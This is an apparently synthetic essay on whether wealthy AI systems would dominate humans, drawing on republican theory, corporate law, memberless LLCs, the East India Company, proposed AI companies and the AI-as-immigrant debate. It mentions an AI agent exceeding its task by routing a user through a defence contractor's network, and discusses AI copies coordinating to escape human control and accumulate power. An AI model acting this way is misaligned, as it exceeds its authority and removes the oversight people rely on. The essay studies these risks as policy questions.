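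Interference does not dominate you if you control it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When she begs for a drink and he refuses, he is interfering on her terms. No single citizen can control a state this way, but citizens can share control by voting and by contesting decisions through the courts, the media and street protests. If the government builds a prison next to your house, you should have good reason to think you were unlucky rather than targeted by officials.

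Republican political theorists disagree about how much control is enough. Some require only that well-known rules reliably constrain the powerful. Others think the people affected must also have a say, at least indirectly. An AI that followed strict published rules could satisfy the first group even if humans had no part in writing them.

### A friendly AI as master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since tried to find ways to make a superintelligent AI friendly to humans. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) argues that a friendly AI would not make us free, because the pets of kind owners are still pets.

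Sparrow accepts that a friendly AI could help people achieve their own goals by asking what they want before it acts, but thinks they would also need to be able to stop it if its reasons failed to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people could not force the AI to keep listening to them.

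Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against an AI that no institution could restrain, and it doesn't automatically apply to a rich AI that courts can still compel. But it creates a problem for people who would rely on an AI's law-abiding character. If nothing else makes the AI obey a court, its obedience depends only on its own disposition, as the master's kindness does. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes Pettit's theory as requiring an externally controlled will.

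Simpson notes one exception, which is that Pettit allows an internal limit to count if it disables someone, as a phobia does. So an AI that was incapable of wanting to harm people might not dominate them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and worries that they would lock in the AI's idea of our interests, even if that idea was mistaken. Such limits might also wrong the AI. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AIs come to matter morally, shaping their desires to make them willing servants would impair their autonomy.

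### An owner that treats everyone well

Suppose an AI has lawfully bought 70% of the homes in a city, makes 80% of the loans there, and owns the city's newspaper and its most popular social network. Rents are low, loans are fair, and the newspaper prints attacks on its owner. Ana, a teacher, rents her home from the AI and wants to campaign for a tax on its land. The AI could decline to renew her lease, refuse her next loan and show her posts to fewer people, though it has never done any of this to a critic. In many places, a human owner could legally do all three.

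A small landlord may have the same right not to renew a lease, but Ana could then rent from someone else. The AI has power over her because it owns so much of what she needs. Its low rents do not reduce this power. The eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley similarly argued that if England could make the lightly taxed American colonists pay one penny, it could make them pay their last penny.

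Ana therefore has a reason to tone down her campaign, even if she thinks the AI is unlikely to punish her. If thousands of tenants do the same, the tax may fail even though the AI has not done or threatened anything and may not want this influence.

In a second city, hundreds of people own the homes, and some of them are spiteful. Each year 2% of outspoken tenants there lose their homes because of their politics, compared with 0.1% in the AI's city. But the second city's tenants can sue, and they usually find another home within a month. Anyone who counts only actual interference should prefer the AI's city, while a republican could think Ana would be freer in the second one.

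The low figure may not last, which is one reason to side with the republican. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AI's goals change for the worse, the chance that this happens within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The change would affect all the AI's tenants, borrowers and readers at once. But this is an argument about risk, and someone could accept it without thinking that Ana is unfree today. Pettit thinks her subjection to the AI's power is a separate ground for complaint, however small the risk. People who feel that the kind master's slave is unfree will probably agree.

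The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about ranking below another person. As Pettit describes this view, only individual human beings can be ranked this way, and at least one of them must show or feel the difference in power. The AI could not subordinate Ana in this sense, although people who controlled it could. Pettit's account seems to fit this case better. If the AI owned its homes through two hundred differently named companies, Ana might never learn that they had a single owner, but the AI could still shut her out of most of the city's housing.

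### Power used for people's good

The AI in this case uses its power for its tenants' benefit, which is enough to avoid domination even on the stricter of the two views Bales discusses. Bales's example of a basketball coach makes this view attractive. But the players have also agreed to the coach's authority and can presumably leave the team. If the rules tied them to one coach for life, the coach's good intentions would be much less reassuring.

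Good intentions also don't settle who decides what is good for someone. Suppose Omar asks for a loan to open a restaurant, and the AI refuses for his benefit, because it correctly predicts that he would lose his savings. No other lender in the city is large enough to help him, and he has no way to insist on taking the risk. Pettit regards this kind of paternalism as a clear case of domination.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also implies we should hope there is no God, since even a perfectly good God would have unlimited power over us. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts, and argues that a friendly AI that could stop us would be better than one that could never act against our interests. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone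 being able to interfere for the right reasons. Most people think parents should have this kind of power over their children.

This is a good argument against treating non-domination as the only thing that matters. But it doesn't show that the AI wouldn't dominate us, and Luck accepts that it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about parents. Families are valuable as a whole, but giving children legal rights against their parents still made things better. Similarly, the benefits of having the AI as a landlord, such as low rents, don't justify powers it doesn't need to provide them, such as the freedom to evict its critics.

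### Coalitions that could dominate anyone

Simpson argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Suppose three kind masters share a slave, and any two of them together could overpower him. He still depends on their goodwill, so he seems unfree by Pettit's reasoning. But everyone is in this position, since your neighbours could always join forces against you. A strong state could protect you from them, but then the people would have to be able to restrain the state, and a people with that much power could also turn on you. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue. Kolodny raises a similar objection.

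If this is right, relying on a good AI differs only in degree from relying on good neighbours.

Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two men who live nearby would both like to attack her, but could only do it together. Neither knows what the other wants, and asking would be risky. They might become a threat, but they won't have the power to attack her until they can recognise that they want the same thing and agree on a plan. In Lovett and Pettit's contrasting example, the white customers of a café in the segregated South dominate a Black customer even if nobody says a word, because they all know that if one of them orders him to leave, the rest will back up the order.

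Pettit adds that people can be organised for one purpose without being organised for another. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions, but the rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists. Likewise, elections and courts help people restrain a government without giving them a plan for persecuting Ana.

This reply to Simpson seems sound for ordinary people, who usually find it hard to organise an attack in secret, but it may not clear a large population of similar AIs of the charge of domination. Copies of one model might infer each other's goals without communicating, and could agree on a plan within seconds, perhaps on message boards like those that OpenAI's agents built.

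### Rivals that check one another

Splitting the AI's homes among ten competing AIs would help Ana if they decided independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of refusing to rent to her because of her campaign. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. But if all ten rely on the same model to assess tenants, they might all make the same judgement, in which case the chance would be 5%.

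Competitors can also agree on whom to exclude. In 1947 the heads of the major Hollywood studios jointly announced that they would not employ ten writers and directors who had refused to answer questions from Congress about communism. The studios acted like a single employer toward those ten people, even though they were rivals.

Bales suggests two more hopeful possibilities. If no AI is strong enough to defeat all the others, humans could ally with some against the rest. AIs that care about people might also create institutions that limit what any of them can do. An alliance would make people safer, but if their allies could abandon them at any time, people would just be under the allies' power instead. Institutions would be better, provided the AIs that created them could not suspend the rules at will.

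### States and firms that fail the test

Many existing institutions fail Pettit's test. In much of the United States, a private employer may fire a worker for her political opinions. Tenants without secure leases depend on their landlords, and citizens of many countries have no real control over their governments. Since so many institutions fail it, the test may seem to give no special reason to worry about AI.

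But domination comes in degrees, so republicans can compare institutions without expecting any of them to be perfect. They also use the test to criticise existing firms and states. The right to strike and laws against unfair dismissal reduce an employer's power. Public support for people in need reduces it too, because a worker who won't go hungry can refuse a bad job. An AI landlord that had to follow strict rules might dominate its tenants less than a human landlord who can evict them on a whim.

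The ordinary checks on human owners may not work on AIs. A human landlord needs staff who might refuse a cruel order, cares what the neighbours think and eventually dies. An AI could buy up a city without any of these limits, so formal rules would have to restrain it more than they restrain a human owner.

### Contestability as a remedy

Ana can object to the AI's position before it has harmed anyone. A republican can accept Nozick's rule against pre-emptive attack and still support legal protection for Ana, because the AI already has power over her, and limiting that power doesn't punish it for getting rich.

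According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans want three things from institutions that allow people to contest official decisions. Decision-makers must give reasons that are open to public debate, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. The same requirements can apply to a private owner as powerful as the AI. The law could give Ana a right to renew her lease unless the AI proved to an independent tribunal that she had stopped paying rent or wrecked her home. It could also require the AI to publish its lending rules and explain each refusal, so that Omar could appeal. The city could keep some homes of its own for anyone the AI turned away.

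The media would be harder to deal with, because an official who could tell the social network what to show would have a dangerous power too. Requiring the AI to sell the newspaper or the network might be safer, although it would take away more of the AI's property than the other measures would.

Most of these measures would let the AI keep its homes and profits and go on getting richer. Humans could be free in Pettit's sense without owning more than AIs. This is an advantage over any remedy that depends on keeping the human share of wealth above some level. Such a remedy could fail to protect Ana if one AI owned most of the homes in her city but little of the world's wealth.

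However, a right to appeal does little good if the AI can ignore the result. The tribunal would need money, staff and means of enforcement that the AI did not control. Its judges could not safely depend on the AI for their mortgages or for the software that drafts their rulings. Even then, the AI might win every case because it argued better than any human lawyer. Ana would need an equally capable advocate, probably another AI, and it could not depend on her landlord for its computers.

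## Corporations as a precedent for powerful non-human legal persons

Companies are not human, but they already own homes, lend money and employ people, and they can outlive their founders. The Hudson's Bay Company received its charter in 1670 and closed its last department stores in 2025. Companies can also grow very large. Walmart takes in over $600 billion a year, more than most governments do. People complain about companies like these but live with them, and have grown much richer alongside them. An optimist can therefore argue that humans could live with AI owners too.

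Comparing AI to corporations reassures only people who are content with how companies behave. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) argues that companies already do much of what people fear from firms run by algorithms, and that governments seem unwilling to punish the humans supposedly in charge.

### What the law gives companies

A company can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. American courts have also given companies some constitutional rights. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists protection from unreasonable searches, equal protection of the laws, free speech and the right to spend money on political campaigns.

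Companies cannot marry, hold public office or vote in national elections, though firms in the City of London can appoint people to vote in local elections. In the United States, a company also cannot withhold evidence on the ground that it might incriminate itself. Delaware requires the directors of its corporations to be human.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish two kinds of legal person. Natural persons, such as human beings, exist independently of the law, which only recognises them, while fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them to organise dealings between people. They argue that even when a country makes a river a legal person, the person is really an organisation that acts for the river, and that a legislature could abolish this person without physically changing the river.

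Companies are persons only by legal fiction, and they have rights because those rights are useful to people. If AIs received rights on the same terms, legislatures could reduce or withdraw them whenever they stopped being useful. Barnett's argument that AIs may deserve freedom for their own sake therefore needs support other than the corporate precedent.

### How a group can be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on those representations to pursue its goals. A company can meet these conditions without any consciousness beyond that of its members. This argument supports the comparison between companies and AI, which would be weak if a company's actions were only shorthand for what its owners and managers do.

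Their main argument comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors agree to open a new shop if and only if demand will grow and the firm can afford the loan.

| | Will demand grow? | Can the firm afford the loan? | Should it open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. To act sensibly, the board has to overrule the majority on at least one question. For example, it could settle the two conditions by vote and then open the shop, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The company's judgement would then differ from that of most of its directors. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have views of its own, even though it can act only through its members.

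In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively suggests that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents and hold limited rights. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI could not own things because it isn't conscious, since companies own things and aren't conscious either. But List and Pettit hold that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient beings. On this view, a company should have only the rights that benefit such beings, and the same would be true of an AI that felt nothing.

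### How much the differences matter

The most important difference between corporations and AI systems is that corporations need people to do their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company did not renew it. Staff can also leak documents, testify in court or resign. An AI-run firm could lose these checks all at once, though a law-following AI might refuse some of the orders that human staff would refuse.

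Directors and shareholders are a weaker check. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* suggests that someone behind a corporation is always at least partly liable. This overstates their liability, because shareholders normally risk only what they invested, and a bankrupt company may leave its victims with nothing. Still, a director who could go to prison for fraud has a reason to be careful that an AI manager would not have.

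It also matters a great deal who receives the profits. Large American companies pay out most of theirs through dividends and share buybacks, and the rest adds to what their shareholders own. In the earlier example, the wealth of every company with human shareholders therefore counts as human wealth, while the wealth of an AI that owned itself would count as non-human. Some large firms already have no ultimate human owners. A Dutch foundation owns the group that runs most IKEA shops, and nobody owns the foundation. But it has human directors and a charitable purpose, whereas the foundation behind the bookkeeping firm pays for weather simulations.

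Governments can break up or dissolve companies. When the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, the company's shareholders received shares in each of the 34 resulting companies, and John D. Rockefeller became richer. It took years for the new companies to compete seriously. If copies of one AI ran all the companies created by a break-up, they might never compete. Dissolving a company wrongs nobody as long as its owners and creditors get what it owes them, but dissolving an AI that has moral status might be more like killing it or taking everything it has.

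Finally, a company cannot copy itself quickly. Anyone can register an empty company in a day, but hiring and training thousands of good employees takes years. An AI could staff new firms with copies of itself, as long as it could pay for the computing power. Copying would not multiply its capital, however, so an AI with $10 million would have only $100,000 for each of a hundred copies.

The ability to copy is more dangerous where the law gives each legal person a separate allowance. Until 2019, New York let each limited liability company (LLC) give as much to political campaigns as a wealthy individual could, and one property developer gave millions of dollars through dozens of them. The state solved this by lowering the limit for LLCs. It also began counting each LLC's donations against its owners' limits, which works only if someone can identify the owners.

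### A company with no human members

An LLC is a flexible kind of American company whose owners, called members, run it under a private contract called an operating agreement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern suggested that an LLC might have no members. His *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) sets out the procedure in four steps.

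1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it runs on, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The software is still not a legal person, but it directs a company that is. Through the company, it can in practice buy land, sign contracts and hire a lawyer, although the state can regulate the company and people can sue it.

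The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let the company survive the fourth step. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that the same statute describes cases in which a company without members does not dissolve. Virginia's statute even mentions companies that begin with no members. Bayern seems right that the definitions don't settle the matter. But rules that let a company survive temporarily without members, such as after a sole owner dies, are weak evidence that lawmakers meant to let one exist that way permanently. A judge who found the result absurd would therefore have some room to reject it.

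Bayern's better reply is that the fourth step is unnecessary. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. If a court insisted on human members, the founder could instead recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote against every proposal. At most 980 could then vote in favour, so the members could never overrule the software.

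Only one state would have to allow this, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has doubted whether an AI could start an LLC, because the process involves various "human touches", according to Government Technology. This would not prevent Bayern's procedure, in which a human starts the LLC.

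LoPucki agrees that such companies are possible and is alarmed by them. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. An algorithm that controls a company could set up more companies for other algorithms. LoPucki expects AI-run companies to do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to imprison. Crime is a smaller worry with the lawful AIs in this dispute, but even their influence would be hard to limit if nobody knew which companies they ran.

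Founders have little reason to give a valuable business away like this, so memberless companies may stay rare. But Bayern's argument still weakens the optimist's comparison, since the humans who make today's companies tolerable are there mainly because companies have needed them, and the law would do little to keep them there.

### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave its London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For more than a century it mostly bought spices and cloth, and governed little beyond its own trading posts. In 1757 its soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after the Company had conspired with one of his generals. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, which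 probably killed millions of people. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and governed much of the subcontinent.

The East India Company had a royal charter and an emperor's signature, but the emperor signed after losing a war. This was therefore not peaceful disempowerment, but it does show how a trading company with an army can obtain legal title to what it has taken.

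The British Parliament needed decades to bring the Company under control. In 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it money and imposed some supervision in return. It created a government board to oversee the Company's rule in 1784, ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and stopped it trading in 1833. After much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown in 1858. The Company lasted until 1874.

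Optimists can be encouraged that Parliament took an empire away from the East India Company without having to fight it. But Parliament had advantages that humans might not have over a rich AI. The Company needed loans and had to have its charter renewed every twenty years, its directors lived in London, and Britain had a navy. Even so, ending Company rule took 85 years from the first serious attempt at supervision, partly because many members of Parliament owned its shares.

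The East India Company had human shareholders, directors and staff throughout, but they gave Bengalis very little protection because they did not have to answer to Bengalis, and Parliament did not have to either. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, Indians still could not remove their ruler, and India became independent only in 1947.

The East India Company supports the pessimists more than the optimists, since it shows that human owners and staff do not protect people who have no power over them. It does not prove that states can always control powerful legal persons, but it suggests when they can. Humans could control an AI firm, as Parliament controlled the Company, if they still commanded the army and the courts and the firm regularly needed their permission. Without these advantages, they would be no more able to control the firm than Bengal was to control the Company.

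### Companies that humans own and AIs run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company, owned by humans but managed by AIs. They start from the difficulty of identifying which AI did something. In their example, you ask an AI assistant to speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents connected you through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

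Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which can own property, make contracts and go to court. Its human owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. The manager can then give other agents narrower permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Whatever an agent does with such a permission counts as the A-corp's act. A bank could check the permission against a public register in less than a second. A victim could trace the A-corp to its owners, who could normally lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for any significant dealings with the public.

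The A-corp is also meant to give AIs something to lose. An AI manager that needs the A-corp's money for its own goals has a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents it trusts. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and disappear. Salib and Goldstein's game relies on a similar incentive, except that the AIs own property themselves.

Human ownership weakens this incentive. If the owner takes all the profit, a fine costs the AI much less. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner might even withdraw all of an A-corp's assets and close it if its AI had goals of its own. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might instead let their AIs spend some of the assets on those goals, as a kind of salary. This would give the AI more to lose, but some of the A-corp's wealth would serve purposes that no human had chosen.

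Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that without A-corps, the income from automated work may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on human workers, because AIs may have no use for leisure and so no reason to work less. Humans would also keep the vote, and could ban AIs from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it earned a record of good conduct.

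The reply about income is good because refusing to create A-corps would not stop automation. The reply about voting is weaker because it assumes that votes will keep their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The process that is supposed to make A-corps coherent could make matters worse, because if A-corps that waste money disappear, the survivors will tend to be the ones best at accumulating it.

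The A-corp would therefore keep human owners but remove human staff, who are the more important check on ordinary companies. Its owners could end up like the bookkeeping firm's trustees.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) that the state would first test under supervision. Nay, who runs the software firm Norm Ai, had argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from running a company with no human in charge. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, reports that the draft requires each AIC to have a single human or corporate member, and that a contract binds the AIC only if its compliance system can prove that the agent had authority to sign. If the member is a corporation, an AI might run it as well, which could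 defeat the purpose of requiring a member.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points to a conflict of interest, since the official who would run the plan wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm building the system. In October 2026, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The plan was still a proposal on 19 November, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

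### State laws against AI personhood

Four other states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. The first three laws also cover things like animals and inanimate objects. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and the public debate around it was mainly about rights for nature and animals. Tennessee's law is the only one of the four to exclude algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of a person, according to *People Are 'Marrying' Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026).

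Lawmakers have introduced 23 such bills since 2022, and most have not become law. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Missouri's Senate passed another, but a House committee unanimously rejected it in May after business groups warned that it would stifle innovation. Its sponsor, Joe Nicola, plans to try again in January. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them personhood, was still pending in August.

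Some sponsors appeal to the belief that only humans are made in God's image. Other supporters fear that companies would blame their AIs for harm and escape responsibility, and Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that legal experts share this concern. Bayern told Parham that it would be better to consider rights one at a time, because whether an AI should be able to make a contract is a very different question from whether it should be able to marry.

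The four laws change little for now. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that AI systems had no legal rights anyway, so the main effect is to stop judges from recognising any. It opposes the bans because giving AIs some legal duties and property might help make them obey the law, and because legislatures find it hard to undo such decisions. But it accepts that rights could help a powerful AI accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense.

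AI Frontiers also notes that the laws do not address whether a non-person may run a company. These laws would not affect the bookkeeping firm, because the firm is already a legal person and its agent has never needed to be one. The Missouri bill would have gone further and barred AIs from senior management. The firm could have complied by giving one of the trustees the title of chief executive and sending him the same papers to sign.

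## Whether resisting AI competition resembles hostility to immigrants

In 1913 California barred immigrants who could not become citizens from owning farmland. The law mainly targeted Japanese farmers, who were competing successfully with white farmers, and many of them kept farming by putting land in the names of their American-born children. Some people see laws that stop AIs from owning things or running firms as much the same. Nativists, who want to protect a country's existing population against newcomers, say that foreigners will take our jobs, change our culture and eventually outvote us. If those are bad reasons to restrict law-abiding immigrants, they may also be bad reasons to restrict law-abiding AIs.

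The newsletter post *robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics* says the usual questions about AI, such as whether it will take our jobs or obey us, are nearly the same as the ones white people asked about Black people under segregation and the ones the US government asks about immigrants today.

The objection that resisting AI competition resembles hostility to immigrants could mean two things. It may mean that nativists' claims are false, because immigrants mostly don't do what nativists accuse them of. In that case, we can't extend the objection to AIs without checking whether the claims are false of them too. Or it may mean that the claims wouldn't justify exclusion even if they were true, which applies to AIs directly, at least if they have moral status.

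### Hanson on "othering"

Robin Hanson gives the fullest version of the charge that resisting AI competition is a way of "othering" AIs in two 2023 Quillette essays, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* and *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. To "other" a group is to single it out for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it seems dangerously different. Hanson thinks people do this when they expect a conflict and hope to win it by refusing to trade or negotiate with the other side. He argues that in the last few centuries they have usually done better by drawing their enemies into trade. He notes that many critics would find it unacceptable for AIs to replace humans at the centre of civilisation, even if AIs earned that position by the same rules that now decide which humans run things.

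In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson divides the fear of foreigners into fears of strangers, of being outbid by the rich, and of war and theft. Fear of strangers made sense when people could keep the peace only with those they knew, but contracts, courts and treaties now work between people who have little in common. The other two fears can be reasonable, but they apply equally to any foreign country that is getting richer. Until someone gives a particular reason to fear robots more, Hanson would treat them "like generic foreigners", cautiously but expecting mutual gain.

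Hanson also thinks people disagree about AI risk because some are more partial to humans than others. After recording conversations with more than a dozen people, he wrote in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that those who feel more partial to humans also tend to see AIs as more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt, and to care less about AIs' experiences. People who are partial to natives similarly think worse of foreigners' abilities and motives. Hanson argues that these beliefs would be unlikely to occur together so often unless partiality was driving them.

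Another explanation for the pattern is that anyone who thinks AIs are deceptive and dangerous has a good reason to side with humans. Hanson accepts that siding with humans can lead to this belief as well as result from it. A biased person can also be right. The Aboriginal Tasmanians who feared British settlers were presumably partial to their own people, but their fear was justified.

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge in three steps: people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to turn violent or waste the future; neither belief is true; so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for it. In particular, Hanson assumes that the legal incentives that now protect people would still work if AIs held most of the hard power. Carlsmith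 adds that some differences do justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you may reasonably keep your babies away from him. But Carlsmith takes Hanson's warning seriously, because people have often mistaken a group that was merely different for one that wanted to kill them.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that othering also includes the assumption that the others will all act together. Clever people could join forces against everyone else, but they don't, because they have varied interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. Another commenter replied that if most AIs were misaligned, the result might look the same to us even if they didn't act together. The first commenter's point seems to be the strongest part of Hanson's charge, since many stories about AI takeover do assume a single AI side. But the assumption is less of a prejudice when it concerns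 copies of one model, because they really are alike in the way nativists wrongly believe foreigners to be.

### Harari's and Grace's AI immigrants

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 to argue that people should be more worried about AI. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told his audience that their countries would soon receive millions of AI immigrants, which travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors, teachers and border guards to keep out human immigrants. But people who worry about immigration say that newcomers take jobs, change the culture and may be politically disloyal. Harari was not sure this was true of all human immigrants, but said it would definitely be true of AIs. He expected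 most AIs to be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States.

His point about loyalty is a good one when applied to today's AI products. A human immigrant decides where her loyalties lie, whereas an AI company can change a model's behaviour overnight in every country where it operates. But this makes the AI more like the local branch of a foreign firm than like an immigrant. His point also does not apply to an AI that has its own goals. The bookkeeping agent, for example, is loyal to its weather simulations, so no foreign government could count on it.

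Katja Grace makes a similar comparison in *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026), which the blog Really Duck Soup partly reprinted in June. She describes advanced AI as the conservative nightmare of immigration come true. In that nightmare, a society lets in many new agents for their cheap labour without knowing whether they share its values. They undercut local wages, gain influence in business, politics and culture, and finally sideline everyone, including the employers who profited at first. Meanwhile, half the locals befriend them and try to hand them this power. Grace leaves open whether the description fits human immigrants. She thinks AI would be even worse than the nightmare, because AIs' values may be far stranger and their lives are worthless if they aren't conscious. They would also work more cheaply and competently than any human immigrant, and arrive in far greater numbers.

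Grace's earlier post, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), explains why numbers matter so much. Migration can quickly change a place's population, but the world's population has only ever grown as fast as people could have children. Each new person also came with a brain, and even people who sell most of their working hours keep some thought for themselves, which they can use to negotiate or to work out what a politician is up to. AI could remove both limits. Grace doesn't think either change would be likely to cause human extinction on its own, but she worries that the new agents, whose values nobody knows, will control most of the new thinking.

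Neither Harari nor Grace offers much evidence that AIs will behave this way. Still, they are right that the same fear can be a prejudice about one group and a sensible worry about another.

### What the evidence on immigration depends on

Immigrants have done much less harm to native workers than nativists predicted. The economists Alessandro Caiumi and Giovanni Peri estimated in 2024 that immigration to the United States between 2000 and 2019 raised the wages of less-educated native workers by 1.7% to 2.6% and had no significant effect on those of college graduates. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found that immigration had very little effect on overall native wages over ten years or more. Any losses fell mostly on earlier immigrants, followed by natives who had not finished high school.

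Economists still disagree about how a sudden arrival of immigrants affects wages. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans came to the United States in a few months, and Miami's workforce grew by around 7%. David Card found no effect on the wages of less-skilled workers there. George Borjas later estimated that wages for men without a high-school diploma fell by 10% to 30%, but critics attributed much of this drop to a change in which men the survey covered.

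Immigrants can raise native wages by bringing different skills and by spending what they earn locally. From 1991, Germany let Czechs work in towns near the border but not live there, so they took most of their wages home instead of spending them in those towns. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler found in 2017 that when Czech workers' share of local employment rose by one percentage point, native wages fell by about 0.13% and native employment by about 0.9%. Employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer locals, rather than because they dismissed existing workers.

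AIs may be more like these commuters than like ordinary immigrants, because they don't need haircuts, school places or restaurant meals. If an AI or its owner spent its earnings on chips from another continent, a town could lose jobs without gaining customers. The encouraging wage results also depend on newcomers being worse than natives at some kinds of work, which might not be true of AIs for long.

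On jobs, Hanson is closer to Harari than his talk of othering suggests, and he evidently does not regard the fear of losing work to AI as a prejudice. He divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else. He thinks that if AI took over the economy suddenly, most people in the last group would lose their living and might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets, but only if AI suddenly takes most jobs.

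The evidence about immigrants' children is even more encouraging than the evidence about wages. In a 2021 study of millions of American fathers and sons over more than a century, Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues found that the children of immigrants from nearly every country rose further in the income distribution than children of US-born parents who started at the same level. Cultural differences also fade. According to a 2017 Pew Research Center report, 97% of immigrants with Hispanic ancestry call themselves Hispanic, but only half do by the fourth generation or later. Marriage is one reason, since 39% of US-born Hispanic newlyweds in 2015 had married someone who was not Hispanic, compared with 15% of those born abroad.

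Immigrants also change the countries they move to. Paola Giuliano and Marco Tabellini found that residents of American counties that took in more Europeans in the early twentieth century are still more left-wing and more supportive of redistribution. Nativists are therefore right that immigrants affect politics, although whether this is a harm depends on what one thinks of the change.

Immigrant families converge on the local culture partly because older generations die and each new one has to learn its culture afresh. An immigrant's children learn much of theirs from local schools and friends. AIs have a head start, since developers train them on human writing and most can already speak the local language. But an AI has no children who might lose interest in its goals. Unless someone retrains it, each new copy can have exactly the same goals as the first, however well it has learnt to fit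 in.

The process also takes decades, and human immigration is usually slow enough to allow for that. Suppose a country of 100 million people admits a million immigrants a year. Ignoring births and deaths, they make up under 12% of the population after thirteen years. If a million AI agents doubled in number every year, there would be over 8 billion of them after the same period. Even if only one in a hundred could compete with a person, that would be 82 million new competitors. The doubling rate is hypothetical, but no human population could grow nearly that fast.

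### Open borders and self-determination

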